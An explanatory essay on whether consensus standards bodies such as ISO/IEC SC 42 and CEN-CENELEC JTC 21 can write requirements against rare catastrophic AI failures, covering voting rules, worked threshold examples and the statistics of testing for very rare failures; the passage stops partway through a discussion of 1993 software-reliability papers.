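# Can consensus standards bodies write requirements against rare catastrophic AI failures?

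## What standards bodies do and what a rare catastrophic AI failure is

A technical standard is a document that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. It might specify the thread of a screw, the strength of a ladder or how a laboratory measures lead in drinking water. Committees of experts write most formal standards, and the standards bodies that run the committees approve them by consensus. Since 2018 these committees have produced documents on AI terminology, risk management, data quality and testing, and the European Union relies on some of that work to fill in the details of its AI law. AI policy researchers disagree about whether the same procedures can produce requirements against failures that are very unlikely but could harm enormous numbers of people.

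### The bodies and how they relate

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) are private organisations with offices in Geneva. Countries join through a national body, such as ANSI for the United States or BSI for the United Kingdom. Each national body brings together companies, officials, academics and sometimes consumer groups from its country, settles on one position and takes it to the international committee. The ISO/IEC Directives, Part 1 (ISO/IEC, 2026), the rulebook for committee work, requires national bodies to do this. The 2026 edition is the first to give both organisations a single set of procedures.

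ISO and IEC assign AI standards to a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42), which first met in April 2018. ANSI runs the secretariat and an American chairs the subcommittee, though ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) also lists working-group heads from Canada, Ireland, Japan and China. ISO names 26 outside organisations with full ("category A") liaison status, including Consumers International, the European Trade Union Confederation, the OECD and the Partnership on AI. These organisations can follow the drafts and propose new standards, but only participating countries can vote, with one vote each.

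The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association that writes its own standards, including one on algorithmic bias, and has a liaison with SC 42. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024), a policy brief on government AI-testing institutes, describes IEEE as not truly international because so many of its participants are American.

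In Europe, CEN and CENELEC, whose members are the national standards bodies of European countries, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021, with a Danish secretariat. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* page, the committee's job is to adopt SC 42's standards where they fit and to write European ones where EU law or European needs call for something else. Many of the same national bodies sit on both committees, so a delegation that loses an argument in one may raise it again in the other.

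### What counts as consensus

Standards bodies use "consensus" in a technical sense. ISO/IEC Guide 2, a vocabulary from 2004, defines it as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The definition also requires an effort to take all parties' views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. According to a note to the definition, consensus "need not imply unanimity".

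"Sustained", "substantial" and "important" call for judgement, which ISO/IEC leave to the committee's chair. Opposition is sustained if participants voice it at minuted meetings, an important part of a concerned interest keeps it up, and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee wants. The committee's leadership decides case by case who is a concerned interest. A lone engineer can't delay a draft solely because they fear a disaster, nor can a single company because it dislikes the cost, unless the leadership takes the company to represent a larger interest. When the draft goes to the national bodies for formal ballots, the test of sustained opposition no longer applies and the outcome depends on counted majorities.

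Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, which governs how committees draft documents, lets a committee publish a Technical Specification when it lacks consensus for a full standard or when the subject is still developing. Unlike a Technical Report, which collects data and background, a Technical Specification may contain requirements.

### How a voluntary document acquires force

Standards are not binding by themselves. Some spread because everyone gains from following them. For example, railway companies that build to the same gauge can run trains on each other's track. Safety standards rarely have that advantage. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, based on 50 interviews with AI standards experts, Roberts and Ziosi point out that when the harm falls on outsiders, companies usually need regulatory, commercial or reputational pressure to adopt a standard.

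Contracts can push firms to follow a standard. A large buyer can require its suppliers to hold a certificate, and the suppliers then change how they work. Roberts and Ziosi doubt that this will work as well for AI, since the same model goes to customers in every sector and no single buyer has much influence over its maker. Governments can apply the same pressure through public procurement. A health service, for example, can write a standard into its call for tenders, and firms that don't meet it can't win the work. Courts also give firms a reason to comply, though a less direct one. In a negligence case, a judge may treat a published standard as evidence of what a careful manufacturer would have done, so compliance helps the defendant but doesn't guarantee a win.

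A World Trade Organization agreement encourages countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, with broad exceptions for standards that would be ineffective or inappropriate. A legislature can also cite a voluntary standard in a law, which in effect makes the standard part of the legal obligation.

The EU has its own version of this last route. The European Commission asks CEN, CENELEC or a third body, ETSI, to write a standard that turns the general language of a law into technical detail. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. It is then a harmonised standard, and a product that meets it has a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities must treat the product as meeting the parts of the law that the standard covers unless they can show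 otherwise. The Commission describes this as shifting the burden of proof onto public authorities. A company may still prove compliance in some other way, but the burden of proof is then on the company.

For AI, that law is the AI Act of 2024. Its Article 40 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) offers the presumption both to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and to general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. The Commission's request to JTC 21 covers ten areas, including risk management, robustness and cybersecurity, all for high-risk systems. Those standards are late, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delay as one reason for amending the Act. For general-purpose models, MLex reported in *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* that the Commission was holding off on standards while it tried out a code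 of practice. So the European mechanism that gives consensus standards most of their legal weight does not yet reach frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

The presumption also makes a weak harmonised standard more harmful than a weak voluntary guideline, which does little good or harm. A developer that meets the standard can cite its compliance to a regulator who suspects that the product is dangerous.

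### Kinds of requirement

Drafters write requirements with "shall" and recommendations with "should," and only the requirements are binding. If a standard says "The developer shall keep a log of incidents," a company must keep a log to claim that it conforms. If the standard adds "The developer should share the log with other developers," a company that keeps its log private still conforms fully. Under the Directives, each requirement must be objectively checkable.

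An outcome requirement specifies what the product must do. For example, a driverless car shall stop for a dummy pedestrian in at least 999 of 1,000 runs of a given test. The maker is free to choose any design that passes. A process requirement specifies how the organisation must work. For example, an engineer who took no part in the design shall review the braking software before each release. Process requirements can apply where no one knows how to write a test for the outcome, but a firm can complete the review and paperwork and still ship a dangerous car.

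Under Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, drafters should specify performance rather than design whenever possible. A standard for tables, for example, should set out the strength and stability a table must show under load, and leave open whether it has four wooden legs. Drafters should also normally leave out the manufacturing process and rely on tests of the finished product. Pressure vessels are one exception, where even inspection of the manufacturing process may be necessary. They seldom burst but can kill everyone nearby when they do, so the rules already allow some process requirements against rare, catastrophic failures.

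Much of the recent standards work in AI is on process. ISO/IEC 42001 specifies how an organisation should set up a management system for AI. The European Commission found that its goals did not align with the AI Act and asked for a separate European standard on quality management, EN 18286:2026. CEN-CENELEC adopted that standard in July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026).

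### What makes a failure rare and catastrophic

A rare catastrophic AI failure is unlikely in any one use or year, causes mass or irreversible harm, and has little or no record of past cases from which to estimate its frequency or learn its causes. "Failure" here includes a failure of safeguards, such as when a model gives a malicious user help that its developer meant it to refuse.

A low probability of failure should be stated per use or per period, because a widely used system has many chances to fail. If each use carries an independent probability p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in n uses is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a billion and the system is used 100 million times a year, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10 per cent in a year and about 63 per cent over ten years. A million test runs would almost certainly produce no disaster.

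Four cases show where the definition draws its line.

Roberts and Ziosi give the example of a language model that screens résumés for engineering jobs and favours stereotypically male names, because companies hired more men in the past. A bias in one model passes into every product that developers build on it, so the harm can reach a very large number of people and may well meet the "mass" part of the definition. But this case lacks the other two properties. The bias operates every day, an auditor can measure it by submitting a few thousand pairs of résumés that differ only in the name, and there is a long record of similar cases.

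A fatal robot accident falls outside the definition of a rare catastrophic AI failure, even though an industrial robot very rarely kills anyone in a given hour of work and death is irreversible. "Irreversible" has to refer to harm that a society can't repair, such as the permanent loss of a city's water supply, because otherwise every fatal accident would be a catastrophe. Robot deaths also have a record, going back to the death of a Ford worker in Michigan in 1979, and safety engineers have been able to study what went wrong.

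A model that helps someone make a pathogen meets all three conditions. Few users would want such help, fewer could act on it, and nobody has traced an epidemic to a model's advice. An outbreak could kill a vast number of people, and no one can recall a pathogen once it spreads. The case is also awkward for a standards committee because the harm depends on a person, a laboratory and a supplier of materials as well as the model, and a requirement on the model covers only the model.

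An autonomous agent that disables infrastructure may qualify as a rare catastrophic failure, depending on how far the damage goes. An agent here is an AI system that carries out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Taking a local utility's website offline for an afternoon would be an ordinary incident, but shutting down a national grid for weeks in winter would be a catastrophe. There is no record of an agent doing the latter. Engineers know a lot about blackouts caused by storms and human attackers, which helps them estimate the damage but hardly helps them estimate how often an agent would cause a blackout. The low probability is the weakest part of the classification because it is an assumption, and it becomes less reliable as people hand more work to agents.

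### Two views of what consensus produces

Sceptics hold that consensus produces only the minimum that everyone will accept. If a strict requirement would be expensive for some participants, they have strong reason to attend and keep objecting. If they are numerous enough to be an "important part" of the interests concerned, the others must weaken the requirement or give up on agreement. The people who would suffer in a catastrophe have no comparable reason to attend. Each of them faces a tiny risk, most have never heard of the committee, and some are not yet born.

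The drafting rules have the same effect. ISO/IEC allow only characteristics "suitable for international acceptance" and tell drafters to take account of current market conditions. Standards should also be based on the consolidated results of science and experience, which barely exist for a failure with no past cases. The deadline also helps objectors, because under Part 1 the central office cancels a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. A project leader close to that limit may well prefer a weak standard to none, and in Europe the presumption of conformity could then protect companies that meet only that weak standard.

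One argument for consensus is that it draws on knowledge no ministry has in full. Developers, testers, security researchers and the people who run hospitals and power grids each know part of how advanced AI systems fail. A committee that must respond to every comment can gather what they know and catch requirements that sound strict but would fail in practice. Another argument is that agreement brings adoption. ISO/IEC call consensus a necessary condition for standards that people will accept and widely use, and adoption matters more for catastrophes than for most harms. A biased hiring tool mainly hurts applicants where companies use it, but a pathogen crosses borders, so a single developer outside the rules can bring disaster even to the country with the strictest ones. On this view, a moderate standard that nearly all the world's developers apply is better than a demanding one that half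 of them ignore.

The limited evidence so far on these claims is mixed. The experts whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed credited the international bodies with strong reputations, robust processes and broad representation. They also reported that few companies adopt international AI standards, with ISO/IEC 42001 an exception, so consensus may be necessary for adoption but not sufficient. Roberts and Ziosi studied bias in language models, which has many past cases, and they conclude that the traditional bodies should handle well-established issues and leave the newest technical ones to faster partners. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* casts more doubt on the claim about pooled knowledge. Based on judgement rather than measurement, it rates an arrangement with SC 42's broad membership high on legitimacy but low on both expertise and responsiveness.

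Some invented numbers make the disagreement more exact. Suppose that the risk is spread evenly over all developers. If 30 per cent of them adopt a strict rule that cuts each adopter's risk by 60 per cent, the total falls by 18 per cent. If 90 per cent adopt a consensus standard that cuts each adopter's risk by 40 per cent, roughly what the defender expects, the total falls by 36 per cent. If the standard cuts each adopter's risk by only 10 per cent, roughly what the sceptic expects, the total falls by 9 per cent, which is worse than under the strict rule. If a handful of frontier developers account for nearly all of the risk, worldwide adoption matters much less than what those few companies agree to do.

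## Who votes on a standard, and what voting models predict

How strict a consensus standard can be depends partly on how many participants can stop it. In ISO and IEC, that number changes as a draft advances. In the early stages a chair weighs objections, and in the later ones national bodies cast votes that the chair can't override.

### From proposal to publication

The current rules are only months old. ISO (2026) told its members in a May letter that the new edition of Part 1 would take effect on 5 October and replace the separate supplement that covered SC 42, the AI subcommittee.

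A subject too immature for a timetable can start as a preliminary work item. The committee then has 24 months to turn it into a formal proposal, or the item lapses. A national body, another committee or an organisation with category A liaison status can also make a formal proposal directly. P-members, the national bodies that have committed to take part and vote, normally have 12 weeks to vote on the proposal. Two-thirds of those voting must approve it, and in a committee with 17 or more P-members at least five must also name experts to do the work. If only a few countries have the necessary knowledge, the committee may ask its supervisory board to accept fewer. That exception could help with frontier AI, because only a few countries have companies that build it.

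A working group of experts writes the first draft. National bodies appoint most of them, but these experts act in a personal capacity, so an engineer can support a requirement that her own country later votes against. The draft then goes to the whole committee for 8 to 16 weeks of comments, and the committee must respond to every comment. Revised drafts follow until the chair judges that there is consensus or the committee gives up.

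The chair has no vote and must set aside any national position, but has considerable power when someone declares a sustained opposition. The committee's leadership first decides whether the objection qualifies. If it doesn't, the leadership records it and carries on. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but may fail. ISO/IEC state that "a sustained opposition is not akin to a right to veto", and the objector can then only appeal. In case of doubt, the leadership may treat a two-thirds vote of the P-members as sufficient.

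A determined chair can therefore advance a strict draft even if the companies that would pay to comply with it object, or a weak draft even if a safety group objects. But the chair also has to consider later ballots, where the draft will fail if the objecting companies have persuaded enough national bodies to vote against it.

The next stage is the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to all national bodies, including those that took no part in the committee. If the draft passes and needs no technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If it passes but the committee makes technical changes, the national bodies usually hold a six-week vote on a final draft. That vote uses the same test, and nobody may make technical changes afterwards. If the enquiry draft fails, the committee can revise it, turn it into a weaker kind of document or cancel the project.

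The central office enforces the 36-month limit on projects and also cancels any project that hasn't reached the enquiry stage six months before that limit. Time that laboratories spend comparing their test results doesn't count, so a committee can try out a new test method without using up its allowed time.

### Eight votes out of thirty

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

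Suppose 30 P-members vote and no other national body does. If 22 vote in favour and 8 against, the draft has 73 per cent support, which meets the two-thirds condition, but it fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against it. If 23 vote in favour and 7 against, it passes. The effective threshold is therefore 75 per cent, the figure ISO (2026) gives in a monthly list of drafts.

National bodies from outside the committee can shift the result either way. If ten of them vote in favour, the total rises to 40 votes, and ten negative votes from P-members no longer stop the draft. If eleven of them vote against, they defeat a draft that all 30 P-members support.

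Abstentions make blocking easier. If 12 of the 30 P-members abstain, 5 negative votes from the remaining 18 are enough. ISO/IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expert input or agreement at home. Many might do so on a specialised question, such as how a model could help someone make a pathogen, which would leave the decision to the few countries with strong views.

National bodies vote on the whole document. A country that likes nine requirements and dislikes the tenth can't make its yes vote conditional on removing the tenth. It must accept all ten, or vote no and give technical reasons. An unpopular safety requirement can therefore pass because countries want the rest of the standard, or drafters can remove it so that it doesn't put the rest at risk.

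### Weaker documents with lower thresholds

A committee that can't get to 75 per cent can publish other types of document. A Technical Specification needs approval from two-thirds of the P-members voting, with no separate limit on negative votes, so 20 votes out of 30 are enough. ISO/IEC intend Publicly Available Specifications for urgent market needs. These can also contain requirements, and they need only a simple majority. A committee can quickly adopt an outside organisation's existing document as a Publicly Available Specification through a ballot started by the chair. A Technical Report also needs only a simple majority, but it can't contain requirements.

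Suppose 70 per cent of a committee supports a strict requirement on testing models for dangerous abilities. The committee can publish it now as a Technical Specification, or soften it until a few more countries agree and publish a full International Standard. The specification would be stricter but carry less weight, because ISO/IEC allow competing specifications on the same subject and a developer could pick a milder one. The World Trade Organization agreement also gives special status to International Standards.

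### Who may comment but not vote

Organisations with liaison status have no vote, but the committee must treat their comments like those of national bodies. ISO/IEC offer three kinds of status:

- **Category A** is for organisations that contribute to a committee's work as a whole. They must be non-profit and have members worldwide or across a broad region.
- **Category B** is for intergovernmental organisations that want to follow the work.
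- **Category C** is for non-profit organisations that contribute to a single working group.

To become a liaison, an organisation needs the approval of two-thirds of the P-members voting. A small research institute without members could qualify only for category C. Its experts could help draft a standard, but couldn't lead the project or propose a new standard. An AI company can't be a liaison because it is run for profit, but it can work through a trade association or its national body. The committee shouldn't assume that a liaison organisation's refusal to endorse a draft amounts to sustained opposition.

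Observer countries, or O-members, receive drafts, comment and attend meetings without the duties of a P-member. They can also vote at the enquiry and final stages.

Entitlement to attend is a poor guide to who sits on AI committees, because taking part costs money. ISO/IEC list the expenses as national bodies' direct spending, the Geneva offices (funded mainly by national bodies' dues), travel and the value of the experts' time. For most participants, the experts' time is probably the largest expense. A hypothetical expert who costs her employer $200,000 a year and spends a tenth of her time on a standard for three years would cost it $60,000 before travel. A company can easily justify that if it expects the standard to cost it $1 million a year. Online meetings help, but a consumer group with a staff of six probably still can't justify the expense.

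### Balance rules in the United States

Countries vote in ISO and IEC, and no rule limits how many of their delegates work for the companies affected. In American standards bodies, individuals or organisations vote, and the rules limit how many may come from one interest group.

ANSI accredits the organisations that write American National Standards and requires them to sort voters into categories such as producers, users and general interest (ANSI, 2025). Other possible categories include labour, insurers and the directly affected public. A consultant belongs to the same category as whoever pays for her participation. No category should make up more than a third of the voters in a group that deals with safety, or a majority in other groups. ANSI now calls these limits the "historical" criteria and lets a standards developer propose another formula. These rules are current, since ANSI asked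 standards developers this year to confirm that they comply with the 2025 edition (ANSI, 2026).

ANSI lets each developer set its own approval threshold, but offers an example in which a majority of the group must vote and two-thirds of those voting yes or no must approve. Under this rule and the one-third limit, producers fall just short of a veto. In a group of 30 with 10 producers, a draft passes if all 10 vote against it and the other 20 vote for it. If one of those 20 abstains, only 19 of 29 votes are in favour and the draft fails. Some ballots on North American power-grid standards have failed under broadly similar rules.

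The balance rule is also weaker in practice than the arithmetic implies. Nobody has to test whether one interest group dominates unless an interested party complains in writing, and if the voting body lacks balance, the developer's main duty is to look for more participants. ANSI forbids "undue financial barriers to participation", but that rule doesn't fund participants' salaries while they attend.

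IEEE has a similar rule. The group that votes on an IEEE standard must have a balance of interests, and no single category may dominate, according to the procedures of a committee for the petroleum and chemical industry (IEEE PCIC, 2025). IEEE SA's *Standards Board Operations Manual* makes committees responsible for watching for dominance and reporting it. At least 75 per cent of the ballots must come back, and at least 75 per cent of the votes must be in favour, according to doc.surf's *IEEE Standards Association*, a copy of an encyclopaedia article.

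Under the return rule, opponents can also block a draft by not returning their ballots. In a group of 100, a draft fails if 26 people don't return theirs, however the other 74 vote. *Optimal Dynamic Majority-Quorum Rules* (2026), a theoretical paper about voting in general, offers a justification for rules like this. The organiser of a vote has to infer what the absent voters would have wanted, and a minimum turnout ensures that the votes received are good enough evidence. This reasoning doesn't cover people who were never on the list of voters.

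### Weighted national votes in Europe

Europe's standards bodies vote by country, as ISO does, but give large countries more weight. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), a standard passes in CEN if 55 per cent of the members voting are in favour and their countries have at least 65 per cent of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of members and 71 per cent of a separate set of weighted votes, in which Germany has 29 and Malta 3. Each draft from JTC 21, the joint AI committee, goes to whichever organisation leads on that item.

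When the European Commission has requested a standard, as it has for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC count the votes twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 from the European Economic Area (the EU and a few neighbours). CEN's *Voting policy* describes the double count as a response to a 2022 EU regulation. If the 29 approve the standard, it passes however the other five vote. If the 29 reject it but the full membership approves it, the dispute goes to a technical board, where the 29 make the final decision. Türkiye and the United Kingdom, two of the three most populous members, therefore can't block a standard written for the AI Act.

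Germany and France can almost block a European standard by themselves. In CEN's population table for 2026, they have 33.3 per cent of the total for the 29 countries, and a blocking group needs slightly more than 35 per cent, so they would need one ally, such as Belgium. If Spain abstains, its population drops out of the total and the two can block a standard without an ally. The fourteen smallest countries have about 9 per cent of the population, but they can also block a standard if they all vote against it, because only 52 per cent of members would then be in favour, which is too few to pass it.

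A European vote binds the losing side more tightly than an ISO vote does. Once a European standard has passed in a vote of the full membership, every member must adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. Members also agree not to publish a national standard that adds requirements within its scope, and this "standstill" starts while the committee is still drafting. For example, a country that wants a stricter standard for AI agents can't issue one on its own if a milder European standard covers the subject, although its parliament may still be able to legislate. Under an emergency procedure, a member that finds an urgent safety problem must propose an amendment at once, and CEN and CENELEC then have four months to decide.

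### A worked example

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much these thresholds might matter for a rare catastrophe. It does not describe any actual committee.

Suppose a proposed requirement would avert a disaster costing $10 billion. Each member estimates the yearly probability of that disaster and votes for the requirement if the probability times $10 billion is higher than the requirement's yearly cost. Members have no past cases to learn from, so their estimates vary widely. In this example, the estimates follow a lognormal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), with a median of 1 in 10,000 and a standard deviation of one factor of ten. About two-thirds of the members therefore put the probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000.

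The median member values the requirement at 1/10,000 × $10 billion, or $1 million a year. Under a 75 per cent rule, however, the member at the 25th percentile of estimates casts the deciding vote. That member's estimate is 0.67 standard deviations below the median, or about 1 in 47,000, which makes the requirement worth only $0.2 million a year. The mean estimate is 14 times the median, which would make the requirement worth $14 million a year. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation in natural logarithms, here ln 10, or about 2.3.

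| Votes needed | Document with this rule | Highest yearly cost that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | Publicly Available Specification | $1 million |
| Two-thirds | Technical Specification | $0.37 million |
| Three-quarters | International Standard, if only P-members vote | $0.21 million |
| All of 30 members | None (for comparison) | About $0.01 million |

A requirement that costs $500,000 a year would win 62 per cent of the votes, enough for a Publicly Available Specification but not for a Technical Specification or an International Standard, even though the median member thinks it is worth twice its cost. This supports the sceptics' claim that consensus weakens requirements. The last row supports the defenders, because if consensus meant unanimity, the voter most cautious about spending would decide, and the limit would typically fall to about $10,000. The actual limit is about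 twenty times higher because sustained opposition is not a veto and members then decide by a counted majority.

The committee should not necessarily aim for $14 million. Half of that figure comes from the 1 per cent of members who put the yearly probability above 2 per cent, and most committees of 30 would have no such member. If the estimates are independent readings of the same risk, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the median is the better guide and the requirement is worth about $1 million. If the spread reflects how uncertain any well-informed person ought to be, the mean is the right figure, because the small chance that the risk is very high accounts for most of the expected loss. Either way, the 75 per cent rule sets the limit too low, by a factor of 5 using the median and 67 using the mean.

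The model also assumes that members vote on the opinions they arrived with, although the main purpose of a committee is discussion. Suppose that discussion halves the spread of estimates, to half an order of magnitude, without moving the median. The deciding member then values the requirement at $0.46 million and the mean estimate is $1.9 million, so the gap shrinks from 67-fold to about fourfold. Discussion could help more if the members with high estimates have seen evidence that the others haven't, such as an AI model's results on a dangerous task. It could also do harm if the companies that face the cost send the most persuasive experts.

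Some members may vote out of duty rather than by this calculation. If a fifth of all members always support safety requirements, the limit rises from $0.21 million to $0.32 million. If a fifth always oppose costly requirements, it falls to $0.03 million. Committed opponents change the limit much more than the same number of committed supporters, because a fifth of the votes is most of what a blocking minority needs.

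In a committee of countries, though, many members would have no frontier developer and would pay nothing to comply, so they might support any requirement that offers some protection. One vote per country then favours strict rules. That's an advantage over a committee of companies, but it could produce a standard that the countries with the developers voted against and that their companies ignore.

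The threshold also protects strict requirements once they are in a standard. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes one purpose of supermajority rules as protecting the status quo from accidental majorities. In the example, a requirement already in force would stay until three-quarters of members thought it wasn't worth the money, which happens only when it costs more than $4.7 million a year. A requirement that costs between $0.21 million and $4.7 million a year can therefore neither get into the standard nor be voted out of it. If a disaster raised everyone's estimates for a few years, a committee could adopt strict rules that would last long after those estimates fell.

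This protection doesn't cover withdrawal. Revising a standard requires the full voting procedure, but the members of CEN and CENELEC can generally withdraw one by simple majority. In the example, opponents could do that once the yearly cost passed $1 million. Members may hesitate to lose a whole standard over one requirement, but opponents can still use the threat of withdrawal to bargain.

### Consensus as a war of attrition

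The voting example does not account for time. Real committees can spend years on successive drafts before anyone votes, and a participant may win by holding out longer than the others can.

*Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization* (Joseph Farrell and Timothy Simcoe, 2012) models consensus standard-setting as a war of attrition. Rival sponsors each want the committee to adopt their own proposal, and each knows how good its own proposal is but not how good the other's is. They can't pay each other or compromise, so each waits for the other to give in, even though delay hurts both.

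Waiting tends to select the better proposal, because its sponsor has more to gain from winning and so tends to hold out longer. Farrell and Simcoe found that this benefit sometimes justifies the delay, but that sometimes choosing a proposal at random on the first day would be better. They also found that a neutral participant who can break deadlocks may improve on either waiting or choosing at random, even without knowing which proposal is better. A committee chair who can override sustained opposition has a similar role. Reducing the sponsors' vested interests also shortens the delay, and can give them more reason to improve their proposals beforehand.

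A simpler textbook version shows where the delay comes from. Suppose the two proposals are equally good and everyone knows it. Each sponsor gets W if its own proposal wins and L if the other's does, and discounts future gains at a rate of r a year. In the symmetric equilibrium, each sponsor gives in at random, at a rate of rL/(W − L) a year. At that rate, the chance that the rival will soon give in exactly offsets what a sponsor loses by waiting. The expected delay is (W − L)/(2rL) years.

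If r is 10 per cent, L is 10 and W is 12, the expected delay is one year. If W rises to 16, the expected delay is three years, the normal maximum for an ISO project. The standard is still worth 10 to the loser, and only the extra gain from winning has grown. On average the sponsors gain nothing from fighting, since each expects a payoff of 10, the same as if it had given in at once. If they tossed a coin on the first day instead, each would expect 11 when W is 12 and 13 when W is 16.

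These models fit a dispute over which plug or file format to use, where everyone wants a standard and each side wants its own. With a safety requirement, a developer that would have to pay for expensive tests may prefer no standard at all. Such a developer saves money with every year of delay, so it has no reason to concede, and nothing in the models would force it to. The people the tests would protect lose from the delay, but they aren't on the committee and can't concede or hold out. A deadline doesn't help them if the project ends when the deadline passes. They need a chair who will move the draft forward, or a regulator who will act if the committee fails.

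Simcoe tested a related model in *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), using data from the Internet Engineering Task Force, an open organisation that writes many of the technical standards used to run the internet and works by what it calls rough consensus. Its production of standards slowed between 1993 and 2003, while the internet was turning from a research network into a large business. Simcoe examined whether commercial conflict caused the slowdown.

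Simcoe measured how long drafts took to get through the process and how large a part private companies played in the working groups. He also compared drafts meant to become standards with drafts that the same organisation published without that status. Both kinds went through many of the same people and procedures, but companies had much less reason to fight over a document that set no standard. If the organisation had only become larger or busier, both kinds should have slowed down by a similar amount. The drafts meant to become standards slowed down more, and Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain as the internet became commercial.

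The comparison rules out some other explanations, but companies may have joined the groups with the hardest technical problems, and those groups would have taken longer anyway. The finding is still a warning for AI, where the companies affected have far more money at stake than most internet firms did in 1993.

However, this is a warning about speed, because Simcoe measured how long agreement took, and neither he nor Farrell measured how much harm the resulting standards prevented. A committee that takes three years may have used them to find a flaw in a test or to remove the test altogether, and the dates on the drafts don't show which.

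## The rule that requirements must be verifiable, and the statistics of rare failure

A draft can have the support of every country on the committee and still break the drafting rules in Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives. Two clauses in Part 2 make it hard to write a limit on how often a catastrophe may happen. The current text is the ninth edition, from 2021, which Japan's standards organisations still cite in their slides on the new Part 1 (JISC/JSA, 2026).

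### What drafters may write

Clause 5.4 sets out the preference for performance requirements over design requirements, and for tests of the finished product over rules about how to make it. But ISO/IEC warn that specifying performance can lead to "complicated, costly and lengthy testing procedures", and ask drafters to consider describing the product instead. If nobody can work out what performance is necessary, drafters may name a material or product, as long as they also allow any other proved equally suitable. The exception for pressure vessels, which lets inspectors check how a manufacturer builds them, makes sense because bursting one boiler in a test reveals little about whether the next one has a bad weld.

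Clause 5.5 is stricter, because it says that every requirement must be verifiable. Drafters may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong", which ISO/IEC regard as subjective. They may specify a product's stability, reliability or lifetime only if a known test can confirm the figure "in a reasonably short time", and a manufacturer's guarantee cannot replace that test. The wording is the same as in the 2018 edition.

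Suppose a committee wants to stop AI models from helping people make pathogens. "The model shall be adequately safe" fails the clause because it is subjective. "The model shall give such help in fewer than one in a billion conversations" is objective, but it is a reliability claim that nobody could check in a reasonable time. "Before each release, five biologists from outside the company shall spend 200 hours trying to obtain such help, and the developer shall record the results" passes, because an auditor can check the contracts, timesheets and records. The committee would need a further requirement to cover what happens if the biologists succeed.

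The clause leaves some room for judgement. ISO/IEC don't define "reasonably short", so a committee could accept a test that takes a year. The ban also applies only while no test method is known, so a faster test would make a new requirement possible.

Committees also have recent guidance on writing standards that people can check. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), the second edition of ISO/IEC 17007, separates three kinds of provision: requirements for the thing being assessed, methods for a particular check (such as a test), and rules for the whole scheme, including the organisations that do the checking. In the biologists example, the requirement that outsiders attack the model would be separate from the instructions for the attack and from the qualifications of the auditor who reviews it. Another of the document's principles is neutrality about who does the assessment, so a committee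 that wants to stop developers from certifying themselves would probably have to say so in the rules for the scheme.

ISO/IEC list processes, designs, data, claims, organisations and management systems, as well as products, among the things an assessor can examine. The assessor can check these by audit, design review or inspection as well as by test. The verifiability rule therefore allows committees to write requirements for things they can't measure in a laboratory, but it prevents them from setting a failure rate that nobody can test. A short calculation shows how soon a failure rate becomes too low to test.

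### How many clean trials it takes

If a system fails in a fraction p of trials, each independent of the others, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen n clean trials wants to rule out high values of p. At 95 per cent confidence, she rules out any p that would have made a clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The boundary is the value of p for which

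(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is about 3/p.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 trials with no failures. For one in a million, she needs about three million. In general, showing that the rate is below p takes about 3/p trials with no failures, or 4.6/p for 99 per cent confidence. If she sees one failure and keeps testing the same system, she needs about 4.7/p trials in total, with no further failures, to regain 95 per cent confidence.

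For a system that runs continuously, tests count hours instead of trials. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour, the target for catastrophic failures in airliners, takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 34 years.

If people use a system N times a year, keeping the yearly chance of disaster below q requires a rate per use below about q/N. By the same formula, showing this takes 3N/q clean trials, which is the amount of use the system gets in 3/q years. To show that the yearly risk is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 3,000 years' worth of normal use. This holds whether the system has a thousand users or a billion, because a more popular system collects clean trials faster but needs proportionally more of them.

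### The argument for software in 1993

Two papers from 1993 established this argument for software. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a system, such as an aircraft's controls, that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. Such a system fails on average once in ten billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait about 1.14 million years to see a failure.

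They then examined ways to shorten the wait. Programmers usually fix each fault as they find it, so the failure rate falls, and engineers can fit a curve to it and extend the curve. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. The target for a flight system that handles ten inputs a second is about 3 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs. If the failure rate kept following the curve down to that target, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

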